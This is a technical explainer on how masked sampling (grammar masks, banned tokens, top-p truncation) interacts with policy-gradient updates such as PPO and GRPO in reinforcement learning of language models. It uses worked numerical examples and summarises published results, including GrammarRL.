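# What the policy gradient sees when tokens are masked during reinforcement learning of language models

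## Masked sampling and the policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own output. The model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers often restrict which tokens (words and word fragments) the model can generate. They usually do this with a mask, which removes forbidden tokens at each step before the sampler picks one. Some RL training runs use responses sampled with a mask. Those responses follow a different distribution from the model's own, and the effect of the update depends on how the training program accounts for the difference.

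### From logits to a response

Given a prompt and the tokens generated so far, a language model outputs one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

π(v | s) = exp(ℓ_v) / Σ_w exp(ℓ_w)

Here s is the prompt plus the prefix, ℓ_v is the logit of token v, and w runs over the whole vocabulary. In RL, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and the unconstrained policy π is the one with no mask applied. All tokens share one denominator, so raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token.

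The sampler draws a token from π and appends it to the prefix, and the model runs again. This repeats until an end-of-text token appears. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this loop in standard RL terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state adds that token. The reward arrives only at the last token. A response sampled for training is called a rollout. Its probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that many training programs treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward. The sum makes that view compatible with the token-by-token one.

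### The policy-gradient estimator

Training aims to maximise J, the expected reward of a rollout. A program cannot differentiate through the random draw of a token, so policy-gradient methods use an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applied to J = Σ π(y) R(y), where y runs over all responses and R is the reward, the identity gives

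∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from π, and sampling can estimate an average. Splitting the log-probability into tokens and replacing the reward with an advantage A (how much better the rollout or token did than a baseline) yields the update for one token:

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇log π(token | s)

The gradient points in the direction that makes the token more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

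π plays two roles in this derivation: it produces the rollouts, and it is the function that the program differentiates. The derivation holds only if both roles go to the same distribution. The usual argument for baselines carries the same condition. Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its expected value alone, because ∇log π averages to zero over tokens drawn from π. Over tokens drawn from some other distribution it generally does not.

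For a softmax, the logit of the sampled token receives a gradient of 1 minus its probability, and every other logit receives minus its own probability. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions whose logits all equal 1.0, so each has probability 0.25. If the first action is sampled and the return is 1, the gradient is 0.75 on that action's logit and −0.25 on each of the other three. An action can therefore receive a gradient without being sampled. Its logit falls when the sampled action has a positive advantage and rises when the advantage is negative.

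In this toy case, the logits are the parameters. A real model computes its logits from shared weights, so an update at one prefix also changes the logits at other prefixes, by amounts that can't be predicted from the logits alone.

### What PPO and GRPO add

Most RL on language models uses some elaboration of this estimator. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), takes its baseline from a learned value function that predicts future reward at each token. For language models, this function is usually a second network about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use this second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and assigns the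 result to every token of the response. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

Both methods can take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts. After the first step, the current policy no longer matches the one that produced the batch, so both methods multiply the advantage by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. This ratio is an importance weight, which lets samples from one distribution be used to estimate averages over another. Clipping limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The objective then takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so moving the ratio further outside this range can lower the objective but not raise it.

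*DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling. With that schedule, the ratio equals one at the update if the sampler and the training program compute the probability in the same way. This condition fails if only one of the two programs applies a mask.

The last addition is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. PPO for language models subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss. Lambert reports that many programs for training reasoning models turn the penalty off. Raschka reports in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that DeepSeek V3.2 keeps it, with a separate weight for each domain that can be zero for mathematics.

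### How a mask works

XGrammar's *Constrained Decoding*, the documentation of an open-source library for structured output, describes the procedure at each step:

1. From the prefix, the library works out which tokens may come next and writes the answer as a string of ones and zeros, one per vocabulary entry.
2. The inference program sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity.
3. Softmax gives those tokens probability zero and shares the whole probability among the allowed tokens.
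4. The sampler draws a token, the library records it, and the next mask follows from the longer prefix.

Some programs use a very large negative number instead of minus infinity. Huang and Ontañón give the example of −1 × 10^8, which makes the probability of a forbidden action practically zero.

The masks discussed here change which tokens the sampler can draw at a position. RL training also uses loss masks, which exclude positions from the update. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL in practice, a loss mask excludes tokens that a tool or environment inserted into the rollout, since the model did not generate them.

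The most common use of masking is to enforce a grammar or schema, for instance so that the output is always valid JSON or SQL. A token is allowed if the text so far, with that token added, can still be completed into a valid output. The end-of-text token is allowed only once the output is complete. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, a finite-state machine can track the position in the schema and filter out invalid tokens. Grammar masks are also used in training. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to grammar-masked rollouts from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One task was translation into sign-language glosses, which are written labels for signs, using a grammar that allowed 16,120 glosses.

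Masks also keep certain content out. A banned-token list removes the same tokens at every step, while a safety shield removes only the actions that would break a safety rule in the current state. XGrammar lists safety among the benefits of constrained decoding, especially for agents, but offers no measurements. Game-playing systems used similar masks before language models did, to rule out illegal moves. The full action set of Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries, and Huang and Ontañón note that a randomly sampled action is typically invalid in games with action sets this large.

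Top-k and top-p truncation are also masks. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both prevent the sampler from drawing very improbable tokens and so keep those tokens from becoming training targets.

Grammars, schemas, banned lists and shields apply rules from outside the model, so for a given prefix they forbid the same tokens even as the parameters change. They can forbid even the model's most probable token. Truncation uses the model's own probabilities to remove only the least probable tokens, so the forbidden set can change after every update.

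### The masked policy and the allowed mass

Two more quantities describe what the mask does. The allowed mass Z is the total probability that the unconstrained policy gives to the allowed tokens at one step. The masked policy π^m is the unconstrained policy restricted to those tokens and rescaled to sum to one:

Z(s) = Σ π(v | s), summed over the allowed tokens v

π^m(v | s) = π(v | s) / Z(s) for an allowed token, and 0 for a forbidden one

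Taking logarithms for an allowed token gives the identity on which the later derivations rest:

log π^m = log π − log Z

Both terms on the right depend on the model's parameters. For a whole response, the masked log-probability is the unconstrained log-probability minus the sum of log Z over the steps. Masking divides the probabilities of all allowed tokens by the same number, Z, so it preserves their relative odds but discards the size of Z. Tuccio and colleagues observe that a valid response made of tokens with low unconstrained probability can still have a high probability under the mask.

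How small Z can get depends on what sets the mask. Under top-p truncation, Z cannot fall below p, so with p = 0.95 the mask removes at most 5% of the probability. An outside rule sets no such floor. According to XGrammar's documentation, constrained decoding does little harm to generation, because constraints change nothing for a model that already generates correct responses. That is a fair description of the case where Z is close to one. Tuccio and colleagues start from the opposite case, illustrated by a model that puts most of its probability on words outside the grammar, such as "great" and "huge". A decoder that always takes the most likely allowed token then picks "real" from the few improbable options left and produces "real disaster", where the correct output was "major success".

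Z is also local, in that it measures the probability of the tokens allowed at the current step, not how likely the model is to finish with a valid response. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove with a small example that masking step by step gives a different distribution from keeping only the valid responses of an unmasked model. Suppose the valid responses are "x" and "yx". The model starts with x 60% of the time and with y 40% of the time. After x it stops with probability 0.1, and after y it continues with x with probability 0.01 and then stops. Both tokens are allowed at the first step, so Z = 1 and the masked sampler starts with y 40% of the time. Among complete valid responses from the unmasked model, only 0.004 / (0.06 + 0.004), or about 6%, start with y. From here on, π^m means the step-by-step version, because that is what masked samplers draw from.

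### A three-token example

A one-token response from a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and f, is enough to show the arithmetic. A rule from outside the model forbids f. Token a earns a reward of 1 and token b earns 0.

| Token | Status | Logit | exp(logit) | π | π^m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | allowed | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1 |
| b | allowed | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| f | forbidden | 2.77 | 16 | 0.80 | 0 | never scored |

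The exponentials sum to 20, and dividing each by 20 gives the probabilities in the π column. Setting the logit of f to minus infinity removes its 16 from the sum. The remaining exponentials, 3 and 1, sum to 4, so the masked probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The allowed tokens have total probability Z = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2 under π. For token a, the identity is log 0.75 = log 0.15 − log 0.2, or −0.29 = −1.90 + 1.61.

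For the same model, top-p truncation with p = 0.9 would keep f and a, whose probabilities add up to 0.95, and remove b. The outside rule forbids the most probable token, which truncation would drop last.

Suppose a GRPO trainer draws four rollouts from the masked policy and gets a three times and b once, in proportion to their probabilities. The mean reward is 0.75. The advantages are 0.25 for each a and −0.75 for the b, or about 0.58 and −1.73 after dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43. The mean reward overstates how well the model would do without the mask. It would then produce the rewarded token, a, only 15% of the time and f 80% of the time.

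The rollouts do not show that difference. A model with probabilities 0.7425, 0.2475 and 0.01 for a, b and f has the same masked policy, so it would generate the same tokens and collect the same rewards at the same rates, although it would rarely sample f even without the mask. The gradient can still differ between the two models, since it depends on the log-probability that the training program differentiates as well as on the samples. That log-probability involves the logit of f only when it is computed without the mask. The question is then what the update can teach the model about forbidden tokens, which the sampler never draws and the reward function never scores.

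## Log-probabilities computed under the mask

The training program can apply the same mask as the sampler and differentiate log π^m. Sampling and differentiation then use the same distribution, as the policy-gradient derivation requires. NLPO, an algorithm from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), uses such a policy, masked by top-p truncation. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar method, Keep Sampling Mask, in which the sampler saves its top-p or top-k mask and the training program applies it to the policy it updates.

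### The gradient on each logit

The masked log-probability of an allowed token v is its logit minus the logarithm of a sum over allowed tokens only:

log π^m(v) = ℓ_v − log Σ exp(ℓ_w), summed over the allowed tokens w

Differentiating with respect to the logit of token j gives

∂ log π^m(v) / ∂ℓ_j = 1[j = v] − π^m(j) for an allowed token j, and 0 for a forbidden one

where 1[j = v] is 1 if j is the sampled token and 0 otherwise. For allowed tokens this is the ordinary softmax gradient with π^m in place of π. For forbidden tokens the gradient is exactly zero, because their logits do not appear in the formula.

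The identity log π^m = log π − log Z gives the same result. Raising the logit of a forbidden token f lowers both log π(v) and log Z at the rate π(f), so the two changes cancel. A trainer that omits log Z keeps only the change in log π(v). Tuccio and colleagues deliberately omit it to preserve the information that rescaling discards.

In the three-token example, sampling a gives the gradient (0.25, −0.25, 0) on the logits of a, b and f, and sampling b gives (−0.75, 0.75, 0). Averaging these gradients over the three a's and one b in the GRPO batch, weighted by their advantages, gives an update of (0.43, −0.43, 0). The second model from that example, which gives f a probability of only 0.01, has the same masked policy, so it gets the same update. Under masked log-probabilities, the gradient on the logits does not depend on how much probability the model puts on forbidden tokens.

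More elaborate objectives do not change this. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO, a PPO variant and several related methods for models that recommend products by generating item codes. In each method, the gradient of the loss on logit j has the form α × (π(j) − 1[j = sampled token]). The sign is reversed because training minimises a loss. The factor α combines the advantage, the probability ratio, the clipping and any averaging. The paper's formula uses the softmax over the full vocabulary, but the same steps work with π^m. For every forbidden token, α is then multiplied by zero, so no choice of advantage or clipping range can move a forbidden logit directly. A separate loss term can, such as a KL penalty that the trainer computes from the unconstrained policy.

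### Huang and Ontañón's proposition

Huang and Ontañón extend their four-action example by making the third action invalid. The masked probabilities are 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. For the same sampled action and return as before, the two gradients are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

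They conclude that masking does more than rescale the probabilities, since it also removes the gradient on the invalid logit. Their Proposition 1 holds that the masked gradient is the true policy gradient of the masked policy. The proof has four steps:

1. The masked policy is a softmax applied to the logits after they have passed through a mask function.
2. In a given state, the mask function either returns a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant M. The state determines which, and the value of the logit plays no part.
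3. Identity functions and constant functions are both differentiable, so the masked probabilities are differentiable in the model's parameters.
4. The policy-gradient theorem assumes a differentiable policy. The masked policy is one, so the theorem applies to it.

The result also depends on two conditions that the proof leaves implicit. First, the actions must be sampled from the masked policy. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) write the masked gradient as an average over the unmasked policy, but they sample only from the admissible actions, as the theorem requires.

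Second, the mask must not change with the parameters. Grammars, schemas and banned lists meet this condition. Top-p truncation does not, because a small change in the logits can move a token across the cutoff and change the masked policy abruptly. Saving the mask, as DeepSeek does, keeps it constant during the update. The gradient is then correct for the policy with that mask, but it ignores any change in the mask that the update causes. NLPO takes its mask from a copy of the policy that it refreshes only at intervals, so its mask also stays fixed between refreshes.

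Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) report in *Gym-μRTS*, a paper on training agents for a strategy game, that publications usually omit the details of masking and that open-source implementations differ. The version they call canonical uses the replaced logit. The alternative samples with the mask but computes the gradient without it, which gives the first row of the table.

### Minus infinity or a large negative number

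The proof uses a finite constant, while Stappert and colleagues use minus infinity. If the program replaces the forbidden logit with either value, the logit's gradient is zero, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

A program can also add the mask to the logits, as in Alpay and Senturk's definition, where the mask is a vector of zeros and minus infinities. If the program uses a finite number instead of minus infinity, the forbidden logit keeps a gradient of −π^m(f), which is tiny but not exactly zero. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) accordingly gives the gradient for an invalid action as approximately zero. If the number is −10^8, the gradient is exactly zero in practice, because the exponential is too small for the computer to represent and rounds to zero.

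A masking constant closer to zero can leave forbidden tokens with enough probability to be sampled. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use −20 when they compare policies under two different masks. Minus infinity could make the KL divergence infinite, because one policy may give zero probability to an action that the other still takes. Their environments have at most 43 actions, so −20 is low enough. A language model may have 100,000 forbidden tokens at a step. If each has a logit of −20 and the exponentials of the allowed logits sum to 4, as in the three-token example, the forbidden tokens together have a probability of about 0.00005. About 5% of 1,000-token responses would then contain a forbidden token.

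The two choices also differ if a faulty mask forbids every token. With minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero, and the program fails visibly. If the program replaces every logit with the same finite constant, it samples uniformly from the forbidden tokens.

### What the guarantee covers

Proposition 1 guarantees a correct gradient for the expected reward with the mask on. A developer who will always deploy the model with that mask wants this gradient. The proposition implies nothing about the reward or behaviour of the unconstrained policy.

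A forbidden token's probability can change even when the gradient on its logit is zero. In the three-token example, adding the average update of (0.43, −0.43, 0) to the logits leaves the logit of f at 2.77 but raises the sum of the exponentials of a and b from 4 to 5.27. The unconstrained probability of f therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.75. If the reward had gone to b instead of a, the update would have had the opposite sign, the sum would have fallen to 3.49, and the probability of f would have risen to 0.82.

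This happens because the gradients on the allowed logits add up to zero, so the update never raises those logits as a group and only moves them closer together or further apart. Reinforcing the allowed token that the model already prefers lowers the probability of the forbidden tokens, and reinforcing a less likely one can raise it. Whether the forbidden tokens gain or lose probability therefore depends on which allowed token is better and has nothing to do with the rule that forbids f.

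In a real model, shared weights also change the logit of f. A language model typically computes a token's logit by multiplying a vector that represents the prefix by that token's output weights. The gradient through the logit of f is zero, so the output weights of f get no update through it. But the updates that change the allowed logits also change the prefix vector, which the logit of f depends on.

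### Forced tokens and equally good tokens

Two limiting cases show how little a model can learn about a constraint from the masked gradient. In the first, the mask allows only one token. That token's masked probability is 1 and log π^m is 0 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient with respect to every logit is zero.

Forced punctuation in JSON is the usual example. Suppose a schema requires an object with one field, "valid", whose value is true or false, and the tokeniser leaves only one way to write each fixed part. The response might have six tokens, and only the value involves a choice. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures this freedom in "free bits", the sum over steps of the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens. A fixed string has zero free bits, and this response has one.

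All the learning therefore comes from the choice between true and false. Even if the model would open with an explanatory sentence 99% of the time without the mask, it gets no gradient towards producing the opening brace, however high the reward. The forced tokens can also weaken the gradient from the real choice, because the standard GRPO loss divides a response's total by its length. With five forced tokens and one real choice, that gradient shrinks to a sixth of its size.

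In the second case, the mask allows several tokens, all with the same expected advantage. That advantage factors out of the expected update, leaving the average gradient of log π^m over tokens drawn from π^m, which is zero.

In Huang and Ontañón's four-action example, every action earns a reward of 1. The gradient from one sample is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), but the gradients cancel when averaged over the three valid actions. In the three-token example with a reward of 1 for both a and b, GRPO would give every rollout an advantage of zero, whether f has a probability of 0.80 or 0.9999. Sampling without the mask, with a probability of 0.80 and a reward of 0 for f, would instead produce an expected gradient of −0.16 on f's logit.

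### Why no penalty differs from a small penalty

Masking a token does not penalize it. Lassoued and colleagues point out that training punishes a valid action with a negative advantage more than an invalid one. In the three-token example, token b is legal but receives no reward, and its logit falls by 0.43, while the logit of the masked token f does not change. Without the mask, f was 16 times as likely as b before the update and about 25 times as likely afterwards.

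Small penalties also add up over many updates, whereas updates of zero leave the logit unchanged. If each update lowered a logit by only 0.01, a thousand updates would lower it by 10, making the token about 22,000 times less likely relative to any token whose logit hadn't changed. When Huang and Ontañón trained game agents without a mask, agents on the largest map selected invalid units about 198 times per game when there was no penalty for it, and almost never when the penalty was 0.01. Adding such a penalty to the reward function has no effect under a mask, because the sampler never produces the token that would incur it.

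The zero gradient can also help, because a token that is illegal at one prefix may be necessary at another, as a closing brace is in JSON. Zabounidis and colleagues show that penalising an action where it is invalid can, through shared weights, suppress it where it is valid. In Craftax, a survival game, the action "descend" works only at staircases. In agents trained without a mask, its probability at staircases fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and took more than 100 million frames to recover to above 0.01. Masked agents kept it at roughly 0.5 or higher. But masked training gave the network no signal about when the action was valid, and these agents failed when they played without the true mask.

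## Masked sampling with unmasked log-probabilities

A training program can also sample from the masked policy but differentiate log π, the log-probability over the full vocabulary. Huang and Ontañón call this "naive invalid action masking". A more descriptive name is mismatched masking, since the tokens come from one distribution and the log-probabilities from another. This can happen by accident when the program that generates the rollouts applies the grammar but the separate training program does not.

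Unlike the masked log-probability, log π has a nonzero gradient with respect to the forbidden logits. The sign of the advantage determines whether an update lowers or raises them, and the baseline determines how much of that effect remains after averaging over samples.

### The gradient of the allowed mass

Rearranging the identity for the masked policy gives log π = log π^m + log Z, and therefore

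∇log π(v | s) = ∇log π^m(v | s) + ∇log Z(s)

The first term is the masked gradient. The second is what mismatched masking adds. To compute it, write Z as the sum of the exponentials of the allowed logits divided by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

log Z = log Σ_allowed exp(ℓ_w) − log Σ_all exp(ℓ_w)

The derivative of the logarithm of such a sum with respect to one logit is that token's share of the sum. An allowed token j has a share of π^m(j) in the first sum and π(j) in the second. A forbidden token has a share only in the second. Hence

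∂ log Z / ∂ℓ_j = π^m(j) − π(j) for an allowed token j, and −π(j) for a forbidden one

On allowed tokens π = Z × π^m, so the allowed component equals (1 − Z) × π^m(j), which is never negative. Moving along ∇log Z therefore raises the allowed logits and lowers the forbidden ones. The allowed components add up to 1 − Z and the forbidden ones to −(1 − Z). Under top-p truncation with p = 0.95, that total is at most 0.05. In the three-token example, where the model gives f a probability of 0.80, it is 0.80:

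| Gradient | a | b | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇log Z | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| ∇log π^m, a sampled | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| ∇log π, a sampled | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| ∇log π^m, b sampled | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| ∇log π, b sampled | −0.15 | 0.95 | −0.80 |

*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) derives the same decomposition for a method that removes very improbable tokens during training. It expresses ∇log Z as the average of ∇log π over tokens drawn from the masked policy. For the logit of a, this average is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × (−0.15) = 0.60, which matches the table. The masked gradient is therefore the unmasked gradient minus this average, so it keeps only what distinguishes the sampled token from the other allowed tokens.

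### The sign of the advantage

The update multiplies both terms by the advantage A, so the logit of a forbidden token f changes by the learning rate times −A × π(f).

A positive advantage lowers the logit of the forbidden token f, and a negative advantage raises it. Sampling a with an advantage of 0.25 changes the logits of a, b and f by (0.21, −0.01, −0.20). Sampling b with an advantage of −0.75 changes them by (0.11, −0.71, 0.60). In the second case, f gains more than five times as much as the correct answer, a, because it was more than five times as probable before the update. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that a negative update generally raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable alternative gains the most. That alternative can be a forbidden token when the rule comes from outside the model.

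The next table shows the probabilities after one such update on b, with a learning rate of 1.

| | π(a) | π(b) | π(f) | π^m(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| After, with unmasked log-probabilities | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| After, with masked log-probabilities | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Both methods improve the masked policy, which now picks the correct answer, *a*, more often. But with unmasked log-probabilities, penalizing a legal but bad answer moved probability to the forbidden token, and the model is now less likely to pick *a* when the mask is removed. A developer who tests only with the mask would see the improvement but miss this decline.

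### What a baseline cancels

Rollouts with positive and negative advantages push the forbidden logits in opposite directions, and under one condition the pushes cancel. The proof is short:

1. At a given prefix s, ∇log Z(s) depends on the logits and the mask but not on which token the sampler draws.
2. It therefore factors out of the average over sampled tokens. The expected extra term is ∇log Z(s) times the average advantage at s.
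3. If the advantages at s average zero over tokens drawn from π^m, the extra term vanishes in expectation and only the masked gradient remains.

In the three-token example, the advantages of 0.25 for a and −0.75 for b average zero because the sampler draws a three times as often as b. Both methods then have the same expected gradient, (0.1875, −0.1875, 0). Zabounidis and colleagues prove a lemma for matched sampling that when advantages average zero at a state, the expected update of each logit is the action's probability times its advantage. This gives the same gradient more directly, with 0.75 × 0.25 for a, 0.25 × (−0.75) for b, and zero for f, which the sampler never draws.

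Without a baseline, the expected masked gradient is the same as before, but the expected mismatched gradient becomes (0.6375, −0.0375, −0.60). The two differ by 0.75 × ∇log Z, because the average reward replaces the average advantage. The mismatched gradient therefore depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose the developer gives 0 for a and −1 for b instead of 1 and 0. The preference between the two answers and the expected masked gradient stay the same, but the average reward is now −0.25, and the expected mismatched gradient on f changes from −0.60 to +0.20.

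The baseline also keeps the model from learning about the constraint. If a and b both earned a reward of 1 and the trainer subtracted no baseline, the expected mismatched gradient would be ∇log Z, (0.60, 0.20, −0.80). Every update would teach the model to prefer allowed tokens, much as supervised training on valid outputs would. With the baseline, both advantages are zero, so the model doesn't learn this preference.

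For the first token of a response, a group baseline can cancel the extra term exactly in each batch. Advantages sum to zero within a group in both GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the other responses in the group. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for GRPO in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, treating each whole response as one action. If the sampler did not draw a response, its logit changes by the negative of the product of the learning rate, the response's probability and the sum of the advantages. That sum is zero, so the response gets no direct update.

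The same argument applies to forbidden first tokens, because all responses in a group start from the same prompt. It also applies to the opening brace in the JSON example, which is a forced token. Its whole unmasked gradient is ∇log Z, which the group baseline cancels, so the rewards give no direct gradient towards the brace under either method.

Two common changes to the loss break the exact cancellation. The first is GRPO's division by response length. Suppose three good responses have 20 tokens each and an advantage of 0.25, while one bad response has 10 tokens and an advantage of −0.75. After the division, the weights on the first token sum to 3 × 0.25/20 − 0.75/10 = −0.0375, which raises the forbidden logits. If the good responses have 10 tokens each and the bad one has 20, the sum is +0.0375 and the forbidden logits fall.

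The second change is to weight good and bad responses differently. Yu and colleagues divided the positive advantages by ten to encourage exploration. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this beat ordinary GRPO when they counted a problem as solved if any of up to 256 attempts was correct, though it could also make training unstable. The gain fits their theorem, because the advantages then have a negative sum, which raises the probability of unsampled responses. Under mismatched masking, forbidden tokens would also gain probability. In the three-token example, the same change would give f an average update of +0.135 per rollout.

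### Why the term survives at later tokens

The following is a derivation, not an experimental finding. GRPO and RLOO give every token of a response the same advantage, which compares the response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The proof above requires the stricter condition that the advantages average zero at each prefix.

Let V(s) be the expected reward when the masked sampler continues from prefix s, and V(prompt) the expected reward from the start. Among rollouts that pass through s, the average advantage is V(s) − V(prompt), apart from the sampling error of a finite group. GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, which changes the size but not the sign. The expected extra term at s is therefore

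(V(s) − V(prompt)) × ∇log Z(s)

This term raises Z, moving probability to allowed tokens, when the expected reward after a prefix is above average, and lowers Z, moving probability to forbidden tokens, when it is below average.

A two-token response shows the effect. The first token is x or y, each with probability 0.5, and the mask allows both. The second token is a, b or f, with the same probabilities as before, and the mask forbids f. After x, a earns 1 and b earns 0, so the expected reward is 0.75. After y, a earns 0 and b earns 1, so it is 0.25. The baseline for the prompt is 0.5.

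| Prefix | Average advantage | Expected masked gradient on a, b, f | Expected mismatched gradient on a, b, f |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | +0.25 | (0.1875, −0.1875, 0) | (0.3375, −0.1375, −0.20) |
| y | −0.25 | (−0.1875, 0.1875, 0) | (−0.3375, 0.1375, 0.20) |

The constraint is the same after both prefixes. The forbidden token gains probability after y only because y was a worse first choice. Similarly, if "false" is the wrong answer in the JSON example, every rollout that reaches the closing brace after "false" has a below-average reward. The update therefore makes the brace less likely and the forbidden alternatives more likely, even though the brace is the only legal token there.

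The two effects on f in the table are equal and opposite, so they cancel for a parameter that shifts the logit of f equally after x and after y. They cancel only because f is equally likely after both prefixes. If the model gives f a higher probability after bad prefixes than after good ones, the upward pushes are larger and f gains overall, while in the opposite case f loses overall.

A separate baseline for each prefix, such as PPO's value function, solves the problem in principle. If the value function correctly predicts the masked sampler's expected reward from every prefix, the extra term averages to zero at each one. Individual samples still contain this term, so the mismatched update is noisier even where it is right on average. With a fixed baseline of 0.75 in the one-token example, each sampled a changes the logit of f by −0.20 and each sampled b changes it by +0.60, whereas with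 masked log-probabilities neither changes it.

Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods using PPO in a resource-gathering game, with four random seeds. On the smallest map, the mismatched agents earned more, 59.6 against 40, because they learned to fetch resources from the far side. Both methods reached 40 on the two middle-sized maps. On the largest map, the mismatched agents took 49% of the training period to solve the task, compared with 18% for the others, and their policy changed much more between updates, as measured by KL divergence. In later work by Huang and colleagues on the full strategy game, masked log-probabilities produced clearly better agents. Noise from ∇log Z could contribute to this pattern, but neither experiment isolates its effect, and both tested the agents with the mask on.

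### GrammarRL

Tuccio and colleagues use mismatched masking deliberately in a language model. Their method, GrammarRL, trains a model to choose better among grammatical outputs without labelled examples. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. The model samples three outputs under the grammar mask. A beam search, which keeps the three most probable partial outputs at each step, adds a fourth candidate under the same mask.
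2. A frozen copy of the original model scores all four without the mask. The direct reward is the average log-probability per token of the output given the input. The reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input given the output. After rescaling, the two have equal weight.
3. RLOO turns the four rewards into advantages.
4. The loss multiplies each advantage by the unmasked log-probability of the output and adds a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02.

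The paper leaves the mask out of steps 2 and 4 because rescaling hides how unlikely a valid output is. One of its translation examples supports this reasoning for the reward. The decoder starts a sign-language gloss with "THE", which the frozen model gives a probability of 0.82. The grammar then allows only glosses that begin with those letters, so the decoder ends up with "THEREFORE-DESC", through tokens that the model considers almost impossible. With the mask, forced tokens would add nothing to the output's negative log-likelihood. Without it, these tokens account for most of the total, so the direct reward penalises the error. In the 1B model's outputs for test sets of 2,000 examples, the similar error "THERE-DESC" appeared 33 times on average after training on the direct reward alone and 140 times after training on the reverse reward alone.

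Using unmasked log-probabilities in the loss adds the advantage times ∇log Z to the policy gradient at every step. Because the advantages of the four candidates sum to zero and the loss does not divide by length, the extra term from the rewards cancels exactly at the first token and at any later prefix that all four share, such as the fixed opening of a JSON object. It generally remains once the candidates diverge. If the candidate that began with "THE" has a below-average reward, the update makes the forbidden continuations of "THE" more likely. The direct reward tends to be low after prefixes like this, where the model assigns a low probability to every valid continuation.

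Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks. Gloss is the translation task, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In WoS, the model assigns each scientific abstract to a field and subfield, and in CoNLL it extracts names of people, places and organisations. For both of these, the model outputs JSON and is scored by a version of F1, which combines precision and recall. They trained only small added weight matrices (LoRA adapters) for 1,000 steps. The table compares the original model under greedy decoding and beam search with the trained model under greedy decoding, all with the grammar mask.

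| Task | Size | Original, greedy | Original, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | 1B | 0.342 | 0.390 | 0.570 |
| Gloss | 3B | 0.628 | 0.663 | 0.686 |
| Gloss | 8B | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.754 |
| WoS | 1B | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| WoS | 3B | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| WoS | 8B | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
| CoNLL | 1B | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.578 |
| CoNLL | 3B | 0.681 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
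| CoNLL | 8B | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.787 |

GrammarRL beats greedy decoding of the original model in all nine cases, by an average of 9.8 points on a 100-point scale. On CoNLL, however, beam search with the original model beats GrammarRL at every model size. The combination of rewards matters, because with the reverse reward alone the 8B model's CoNLL score fell to 0.597, well below where it started.

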